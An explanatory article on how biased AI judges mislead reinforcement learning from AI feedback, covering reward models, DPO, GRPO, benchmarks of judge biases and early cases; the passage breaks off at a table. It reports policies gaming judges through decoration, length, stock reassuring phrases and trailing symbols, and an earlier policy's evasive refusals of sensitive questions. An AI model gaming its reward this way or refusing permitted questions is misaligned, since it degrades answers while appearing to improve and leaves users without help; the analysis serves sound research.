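# How biased AI judges mislead reinforcement learning from AI feedback

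## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using verdicts on its answers from another language model rather than a person. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one. The model that compares or scores the answers is called the judge. Over many prompts, training makes highly rated answers more probable and poorly rated answers less probable.

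Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to turn text-predicting models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer for qualities like tone, politeness or harmlessness. But human annotation is slow and expensive, so RLAIF uses a model to compare the answers instead.

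### Why developers use AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (2022), an early and influential use of the method, cites scale and speed among its motives. AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and developers could change the training objective without collecting new human labels. The human input shrank to a short list of written principles. The model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and an AI evaluator then picked the better of two answers.

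*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-trained policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, the AI-trained policy did better, with 88% harmless answers against 76%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both kept their advantage over the baseline after a correction for length.

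The experimenters gave the judge instructions, a text and two candidate answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. They normalised these to sum to 1, and the judge's verdict was the resulting soft label, say 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the candidates swayed the judge, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code without a judge, but such checks cover only a narrow part of quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following and healthcare among the areas where developers now use a judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer.

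### Labels that train a reward model

A verdict can reach the policy by three routes. The oldest passes through a reward model, a separate network that learns from preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one) to give any answer a single score. The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score R and that only the gap between two scores matters:

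P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

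Fitting a reward model to the judge's labels does not separate the reasons behind them. If the judge favours quality but also gives a bonus for bullet points, the scores that best explain its choices include that bonus. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, the copying of one model's behaviour into another. The reward model therefore copies the judge's faults as well.

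Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started from, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and because it preserves some variety in the output. In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

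π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With β = 1, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. If it scores four points more, the ratio grows by a factor of 55. Real training approximates this optimum by drawing answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

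Because of the exponential, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore still produce different policies. A reward model's accuracy doesn't reflect differences in reward size, because it counts only correct rankings.

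### Labels that train the policy directly

Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to remove the reward model altogether. Solving it for R gives R = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone, with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other:

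loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. This helps when the labels are right. But when a biased judge prefers well-formatted poor answers to plain good ones, the steps on those mislabelled pairs are largest where the policy had ranked the answers correctly.

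Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of this family still follow much the same curve as training with an explicit reward model, even though the policy never searches for high scores. On that curve, quality depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model and eventually declines. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The paper measured quality with another AI judge, GPT-4, so the exact shape of the curve should be read with some caution.

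### Scores that serve as the reward

The judge can also score answers during training, without stored labels. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. They did this because a reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and goes stale as the policy changes and its answers resemble those less. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size.

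Many recent systems of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second large network to estimate how good an answer the policy should be able to give, so that training can tell a better-than-expected answer from a worse one. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of G answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward r_i then becomes an advantage relative to its group:

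A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a limit on the size of each update. As before, the loss includes a KL penalty. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 answers and took the rewards from a reward model. In rubric-based training, the judge's score can serve as the reward instead.

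Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bias as much effect as a large one. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers and adds 0.1 to the two that have bold headings. If the scores do not otherwise differ, those two answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. A bonus of 4 would give the same advantages. The small bonus has less effect when real differences in quality or random variation spread the scores out, so it has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

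### True quality, bias and random error

Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training is meant to improve true quality, which an experimenter can measure only with a check that plays no part in the reward. Bias is the part of the judge's error that varies with some property of the answer, and noise is the part that is random. A distractor feature is a property that moves the verdict without making the answer better for the task. Length, formatting and self-praise are common candidates. Lamparth and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. The condition matters because longer answers often contain more information, which makes them better. Length is a distractor only to the extent that the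 judge rewards it more than that information justifies.

Random error does less harm than its size suggests, because training in effect averages many verdicts. Suppose the noise in one verdict has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias in favour of headings is 0.2. In a single verdict, the noise is usually much larger than the bias. Averaged over 100 independent verdicts, the noise shrinks to about 0.1, and over 10,000 to about 0.01, while the bias is still 0.2. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts and mostly cancel, while the bias pushes it towards using headings every time.

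Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested the effect of noisy labels in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth, used it to label 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one condition they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The best true reward they could reach still rose with the number of labels, along a curve of the same form as without noise. The curve fit slightly less well, and they suspect that noisy labels require more data before the errors average out. These errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, so they are milder than flipping a third of the labels at random.

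Averaging can't cancel the errors that remain in a reward model once its training ends. Mistakes it took from a finite dataset stay fixed throughout the reinforcement learning that follows, so they affect the policy as a bias would. Liu and colleagues describe how optimisation can concentrate on the region where a reward model's scores are too high, even if the model is accurate on average over the pairs it has seen. Picking the highest-scoring answer among many also favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated this effect for independent, normally distributed noise. The expected gain in true quality equals the gain in score times Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If noise and quality have equal variance, only half of the gain in score is expected to be real. Noise of this kind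 reduces the expected gain in quality but cannot by itself turn it into a loss.

### A worked example

A calculation with the optimum formula shows how a bias can do so. In this example, the answers to a prompt are either good or poor, and either plain or decorated with a distractor feature. Before training, the policy produces good plain answers 45% of the time, good decorated ones 5%, poor plain ones 30% and poor decorated ones 20%. A good answer is worth 1 and a poor one 0. The judge recognises quality perfectly but adds a bonus b for decoration, and β is 1.

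With b = 4, the weight of each kind of answer is its starting probability times the exponential of its score. The weights are 0.45 · e¹ = 1.22 for good plain answers, 0.05 · e⁵ = 7.42 for good decorated ones, 0.30 · e⁰ = 0.30 for poor plain ones, and 0.20 · e⁴ = 10.92 for poor decorated ones. They add up to 19.86, and the good answers account for 8.64 of that, or 44%. The other rows use the same calculation with smaller bonuses.

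| Bonus for decoration | Good answers after training (50% before) | Decorated answers after training (25% before) | Judge's mean score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 18% | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 56% | 62% | 1.0 and 1.8 |
| 4 | 44% | 92% | 1.5 and 4.1 |

Training with an unbiased judge raises the share of good answers from 50% to 73% and makes decoration rarer, since decorated answers are mostly poor. With a bonus of 2, the policy still improves but loses most of the possible gain. A developer who compared only the results before and after training would call the run a success. With a bonus of 4, the judge's mean score rises from 1.5 to about 4.1 while quality drops below its starting level. This is reward hacking, in which the policy's reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

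Any bonus above zero distorts the mix of answers, but quality falls below its starting point only if the bonus is strong, here above about 2.7, and decorated answers are poor much more often than good. If half of all answers are good at the outset, the ratio of poor to good among decorated answers must exceed 2.7 to 1; in the example it is 4 to 1. If decoration were unrelated to quality, good answers would reach 73% under any bonus, and the only harm would be needless decoration.

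The KL penalty does not reliably protect against the judge's bias in this example. With a bonus of 4, doubling β to 2 cuts decorated answers from 92% to 67% but leaves good answers at 43%, because the penalty restrains the shift towards quality as much as the shift towards decoration. Halving β to 0.5 raises good answers to 65%, though nearly every answer is decorated, because answers that are both good and decorated score highest. This gain would not occur if the decoration displaced substance, for example if praise for the answer took up space needed for an explanation.

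### What earlier work on reward models found

Before AI judges became common, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the rise and fall of true quality. Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used those labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d · (a − c · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and c are constants for a given reward model. Larger proxies and more labels made the decline smaller.

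Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's behaviour on unfamiliar answers, since independent noise of the kind described above would only slow the score's rise. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any for which this held. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, in that the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result may depend heavily on the settings.

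The newer measurements by Aouad and colleagues link the safe distance to the amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The square root of that logarithm rises by about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of their experiments.

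Both studies treat the labels as correct apart from random noise. With a biased AI judge, the labels also differ systematically from true quality. Gao and colleagues state that their setup doesn't cover mismatches between labels and what people actually want. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge brings the reward model closer to the judge but doesn't correct the judge's bias.

### The argument in four steps

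The worry about biased judges depends on a chain of four claims, and a real training run can break it at any of them.

1. The judge is biased. Some distractor feature moves its verdicts systematically, which experimenters can test without any training by comparing verdicts on answers that differ only in that feature.

2. The bias enters the labels or rewards. Some biases never get this far. Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders to counter the judge's position bias. A bonus for length also drops out of any comparison between two equally long answers, and out of any GRPO group in which all answers are equally long.

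3. The policy finds the bias and amplifies it. Training can reward only what the policy produces, so decorated answers must turn up at least occasionally among the samples. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, some took hold within a hundred training steps and others not at all.

4. True quality suffers. This does not follow from the other three claims, as the row with a bonus of 2 shows: the policy there is full of decoration and still better than at the start. Testing the claim takes a measure of quality that plays no part in the reward, applied to the trained policy's own answers. A judge's good record on older answers is weak evidence here, because, as Lamparth and colleagues argue, the policy's answers after training come from a different distribution than the answers used to check the judge.

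## Which features sway current judges, and how this is measured

To test a judge for bias, experimenters ask it to compare two answers, then change something that should not matter and ask again. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the same comparison is repeated unaltered, the judge has a bias.

### Swapping the order and editing an answer

The simplest change is to swap the two answers. One question in the test data is "How far are you from Paris?" The better answer begins "As an artificial intelligence, I don't have a physical location" and declines to answer for that reason. The worse answer, in full, is "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The judge first sees the better answer labeled Assistant A and the worse one labeled Assistant B, and then sees them with the labels swapped. A judge that goes by content picks A the first time and B the second. If it picks the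 same letter both times, the judge is choosing by position, which is called position bias.

A judge's bias towards a label can look like a bias towards a position. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked a small Llama 2 model whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model favoured (B), and still did when they swapped the two words or printed (B) above (A), so the bias was towards the letter rather than the position. With P and N as labels instead, its accuracy rose from 15% to 96% on negative reviews but fell from 100% to 75% on positive ones.

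An edit test keeps the two answers in the same order and changes one of them in a single respect. For example, one question lists the stages of a bird's early life, ending when it leaves the nest, and asks what the last step might be. The worse answer reads, "The last step of the process would be: The bird leaves its nest." The edited version adds only a bracketed reference to page 142 of *The Journey of Avian Life* by J. Barnett (2017), a book that GPT-4-Turbo invented for the test. The reference doesn't improve the answer, so if the judge preferred the other answer before the edit and prefers this one afterwards, it has rewarded the citation. The reverse switch means it has penalized the citation.

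Experimenters can also change the prompt and leave both answers as they are. To test for bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a supposed majority, they add a line such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question."

### The CALM catalogue

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected twelve biases in a test suite called CALM, which later studies use as a common catalogue. Besides position and bandwagon bias, CALM covers the effects of length, emotional tone, cited sources (authority bias), famous model names, irrelevant details, the author's supposed identity, and faulty reasoning that ends in a right result. The other three concern the judge's own reasoning or answers: whether it thinks step by step, favours its own answers, or scores an answer differently when the prompt shows it is a revision.

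CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. Verdicts can also change when the same prompt is repeated, so Ye and colleagues also report a consistency rate, the share that stay the same on repetition. In their swap test, ChatGPT kept 57% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 kept 83%, although both kept about 91% on repetition. Claiming that a majority favored one answer changed 39% of Claude 3.5's verdicts. Most of the six judges also scored their own answers higher than other judges did. Qwen2-72B gave its own answers 7.6 on average, while the others gave them 6.6. This could matter in RLAIF when the judge and the policy are versions of the same model.

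### Seven judges in October 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated nine of the twelve tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They left out the three that concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, so the study gives no current figures for self-preference. They instructed every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

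They measured each effect as the consistency rate (the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition) minus the robustness rate (the share that stay the same after an edit). If a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 on repetition and 26 after an edit, the effect is 16 percentage points. They called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval was above 5 percentage points.

They also added citations and padding to the better answer, whereas CALM's examples had them in the worse one. A feature in the worse answer can mislead only judges that reward it, so detecting judges that punish it requires putting it in the better answer. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond the number that changed on repetition.

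| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
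| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Note on an assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Note on an assistant's identity | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

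The 2026 models show almost no position bias, the best-known fault of AI judges. Claimed majorities and famous names also have little effect on them, and notes on identity change no more verdicts than the neutral note does. The large effects come from tone and citations, both of which make the 2026 judges less likely to choose an answer. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the share of verdicts in its favour fell by 55 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 77 percentage points (GPT-6.1 Sol). The direction of a bias can also reverse between generations. Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but it makes all five newer judges less likely to do so.

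Lukassen and colleagues are cautious about calling the two largest effects biases. In the test of tone, both answers reach the correct result and differ only in clarity and coherence, and an angry rewrite can make an answer less clear. The citations are all fake, and some are absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela comments on the bird and its nest. A judge that distrusts an answer with such a source may be judging well, and only a test with real citations could show whether the effect is a bias.

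### The March 2026 benchmark, and why it counts only correct judgments

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which also covers twelve biases. Those missing from CALM include attractive formatting, an assertive tone, flattery of the user, and concreteness, meaning numbers and technical terms that make an answer look informed. The test pairs come from a dataset of human preferences. For the stylistic features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two human annotators then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

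The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts correct before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts correct before the edit)

Zhou and colleagues use only the initially correct verdicts because a judge can be wrong for reasons unrelated to bias, such as a lack of knowledge or attention. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36, then accepts it again after someone adds bold headings, the second mistake isn't evidence that the headings swayed it. A robustness rate would count the unchanged verdict as a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly, and 384 of those verdicts became wrong after the edit, so its BSR is 10.2%.

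DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 come out at about 12%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 35%. Models fine-tuned for judging did no better than general ones of similar size, and the worst of them, Prometheus-7B, reached 42%. Length, statements of the author's race, claimed majorities and formatting had the strongest effects on average across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2. Length misled o4-mini in 31% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11%. Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22%. Concreteness had almost no effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, at under 2%. The race figures, from 13% to 26%, are harder to interpret because the benchmark has no neutral statement to compare with, and in the October study comparison with a neutral statement accounted for the whole effect of identity notes.

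Emotional tone and citations had the largest effects in October but are among the weakest here, with tone at 3% to 8% and citations at 3% to 11% for the same four judges. The studies use different judges, but they also place the features differently. Zhou and colleagues put tone and citations on the worse answer, so a judge biased against them is more likely to choose correctly, and the BSR does not capture that bias.

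The rate also leaves out verdicts that improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from wrong to right in 291 cases, so its accuracy over the whole benchmark fell by only 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points. BSR does not subtract the verdicts that change when the same test is simply repeated, so a rate near 10% may be partly chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain rates of 35% or 40%.

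### Correcting the judge itself

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues left the judge unchanged and trained a second model to check its verdicts. This detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, reasons about whether the verdict is biased, and labels it accordingly. If it finds a bias, the judge receives the reasoning and decides again. The cycle ends when the detector finds no bias or after a set maximum number of rounds.

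An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 points across tests of length, position, claimed majorities and tone. The share of cases they judged correctly both with and without the biasing change rose by 10.9 points. Much of the gain in accuracy came from the length test, where GPT-4o rose from 72% to 91% and Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 92%. But that test was extreme, because the correct option was a bare final answer of about two tokens and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 59% in the claimed-majority test and did not improve in the position test.

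The detector can also become biased. Yang and colleagues trained one version on only the labels, and it did well on the original test set. But its accuracy on length fell to zero on new data in which the longer answer was always correct, because it had learned to object to choices of the longer answer. The version trained with reasoning as well as labels remained accurate on the new data.

Zhou and colleagues retrained the judge instead. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that prominently displayed a distractor feature, then trained the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with a reward for each correct verdict. Its BSR fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the extra answers lowered it to 20.7%, so about 10 of the 16 points came from the new data. The extra answers also made the judge slightly less accurate on ordinary comparisons. On JudgeBench, a general test of judges, it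 agreed with the correct labels 49.7% of the time, against 53.4% when trained without them. Adding more of these answers did not lower the BSR further and reduced accuracy more on most of the general tests.

The retrained judge's results suggest that this training may overcorrect. The judge was right on 72% of the original pairs and 77% of the edited ones, so adding a distractor feature made its task easier. Its training data had stylistic features added only to wrong answers, so a judge could earn reward by treating the feature itself as a sign of a bad answer. JudgeBiasBench cannot detect this habit for style because it also adds the stylistic feature to the worse answer. The October study's tests that put the feature on the better answer could detect it.

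### What a policy would make of these biases

Swap and edit tests show how a judge responds to features that an experimenter changes. In training, the policy can exploit a bias only through features it controls, such as tone, length, formatting and citations. It does not choose its answer's position, the name shown above it or what the prompt says about majority opinion, so it cannot exploit those biases as the tests present them.

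The direction of a bias also matters. Based on the October figures, a policy trained against one of the 2026 judges should drift towards calm, unpadded answers with few citations. This would mainly harm readers who need warmth or a source. This is a prediction, since Lukassen and colleagues did not train a policy. They also only tested judges that compare two answers, while many training runs use a judge that scores each answer alone.

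Counts of changed verdicts can also miss part of a bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. In the tests of swaps, majorities, tone and citations on the worse answer, the typical model kept its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. These shifts don't affect an evaluator who uses only the verdict, but they enter the training signal in RLAIF with soft labels or direct scores. Verdicts changed mostly on close calls. Outside the tests of tone and of citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, against 3% of those above 0.9. Answers that one policy samples for the same prompt are often close in quality, so training may include more close calls than a test set with clear winners.

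A judge that correctly ignores every irrelevant edit may still give a poor signal, because it can also miss edits that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims that changed the correct verdict, such as extending a result from one river basin to all basins or deleting a hedge. Seven judges, compared at a similar level of steadiness, kept the same verdict under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than that it had become more confident. In GRPO, when the judge misses real differences between answers, a small bias is more likely to determine the advantages.

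Finally, the tests cover only features that someone thought to test, in the amounts that a rewriting model happened to add. Papadatos and Freedman write that they did not at first think to look for a preference for the letter B. During training, a policy can come upon a feature that no benchmark contains. Zhou and colleagues warn that policies could exploit biased judgments, but in their experiments they trained judges and never trained a policy against one.

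## Early reports: stock phrases and longer answers

### Reassuring phrases in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* describes an early case of a policy picking up an empty habit under AI feedback. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used 135,296 preference pairs from people who compared answers for helpfulness, and 182,831 from a language model that compared answers for harmlessness.

For each harmlessness pair, the starting policy wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. The judge read the conversation, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) became a soft label, and a single reward model learned from both the human and AI labels.

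Crowdworkers rated the trained policy more harmless than one trained on human labels alone. But with too much training, it replied too harshly to harmful prompts, or added the same comforting language, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it clearly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen.

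The experimenters did not count these phrases or trace them to the judge. A principle that favours polite and friendly answers could plausibly reward reassurance, but the reward model was also trained on human labels for helpfulness, which may have contributed. The reward model could also have scored unfamiliar answers too highly, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers tried several remedies and judged them mostly by reading the results. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. In some runs the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the results. Under the Bradley-Terry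 formula, a 60% label corresponds to a gap of 0.4 between two scores and a 99% label to a gap of 4.6, so the narrower range keeps the learned rewards closer together.

Human feedback had also produced a stock phrase. Anthropic's earlier policy, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often answered sensitive questions with phrases like "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The policy trained with AI labels was almost never evasive.

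Current judges might not reward the reassuring phrases. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested became much less likely to choose an answer after a rewrite made it more emotional. But that test used ordinary questions, and a judge may treat comforting language differently when the user sounds hostile or distressed.

### GPT-4's preference for length compared with people's

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This did not establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

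They therefore compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. People in this dataset also tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4 agreed with them often when they had chosen the longer answer and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The study's measure of verbosity bias is the difference between two rates of disagreement:

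verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

A judge scores zero if its disagreements with people are unrelated to answer length. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4's score means it disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when they preferred the shorter answer than when they preferred the longer one.

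Errors in the human labels can account for part of such a score. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel one pair in five regardless of length. They then choose the longer answer in 56 pairs, 8 of them wrongly, and the shorter answer in 44 pairs, 12 of them wrongly. A judge that always picks the truly better answer disagrees with people on 14% of the first group and 27% of the second, so it scores 0.13 without any bias. GPT-4's score of 0.328 is well above that, but it is not a pure measure of bias. Saito and colleagues add that the measure ignores how much longer one answer is than the other.

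Later studies have found the same tendency in newer models, though not in all of them. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs. In 248 of these (59%), it chose a long answer where people had chosen a concise one. However, the 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues marked answers down for padding.

### Longer answers in two early training experiments

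A judge that prefers length does not necessarily produce a long-winded policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy to summarize Reddit posts using human labels and another using AI labels. Summaries averaged 132 characters for the starting policy, 161 for the human-trained policy, and 164 for the AI-trained policy. Training on human labels therefore lengthened the summaries nearly as much as training on AI labels.

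Both policies also often ended their summaries with unnecessary full stops or spaces. Lee and colleagues suspected reward hacking and removed these symbols before showing the summaries to human evaluators. They noted one habit only in the AI-trained policy, which ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" although the original posts had not asked that. The human-trained policy sometimes invented details, such as an author's age. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, there was no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

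The way the experimenters chose checkpoints may have hidden the effects of longer training. For each policy, they took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, read a dozen examples, and kept the best checkpoint. They would probably have rejected a checkpoint whose answers were full of stock phrases.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger growth in answer length. The policy, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, was also its own judge. It wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model then repeated the process with new prompts.

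The first model in the series learned only from human-written answers and examples of judging. The second and third came from two rounds of DPO on the model's own judgments.

| Model | Average answer length, relative to the first | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 9.9% |
| Second, after one round | 1.4 | 15.4% |
| Third, after two rounds | 2.3 | 20.4% |

GPT-4 judged these wins, so a bias towards longer answers could have inflated them. In a small human check, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they also favoured the later models. This is evidence of a real improvement, but the check did not correct for length either. Between the first and third models, scores fell by about 2 to 4 points on four of five tests with fixed correct answers, including school mathematics, and stayed level on the fifth.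 Yuan and colleagues expected little change on these tests because their training prompts had little to do with them. They listed the link between length and estimated quality, and the possibility of reward hacking, as open questions about their results.

### What remains of the gains at equal length

Lee and colleagues estimated how often one policy would beat another if their answers were the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the human verdicts, using the ratio of the two answers' lengths to predict the probability that the evaluator preferred the first answer. Their estimate was the prediction for a ratio of 1.

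| Human evaluators' comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
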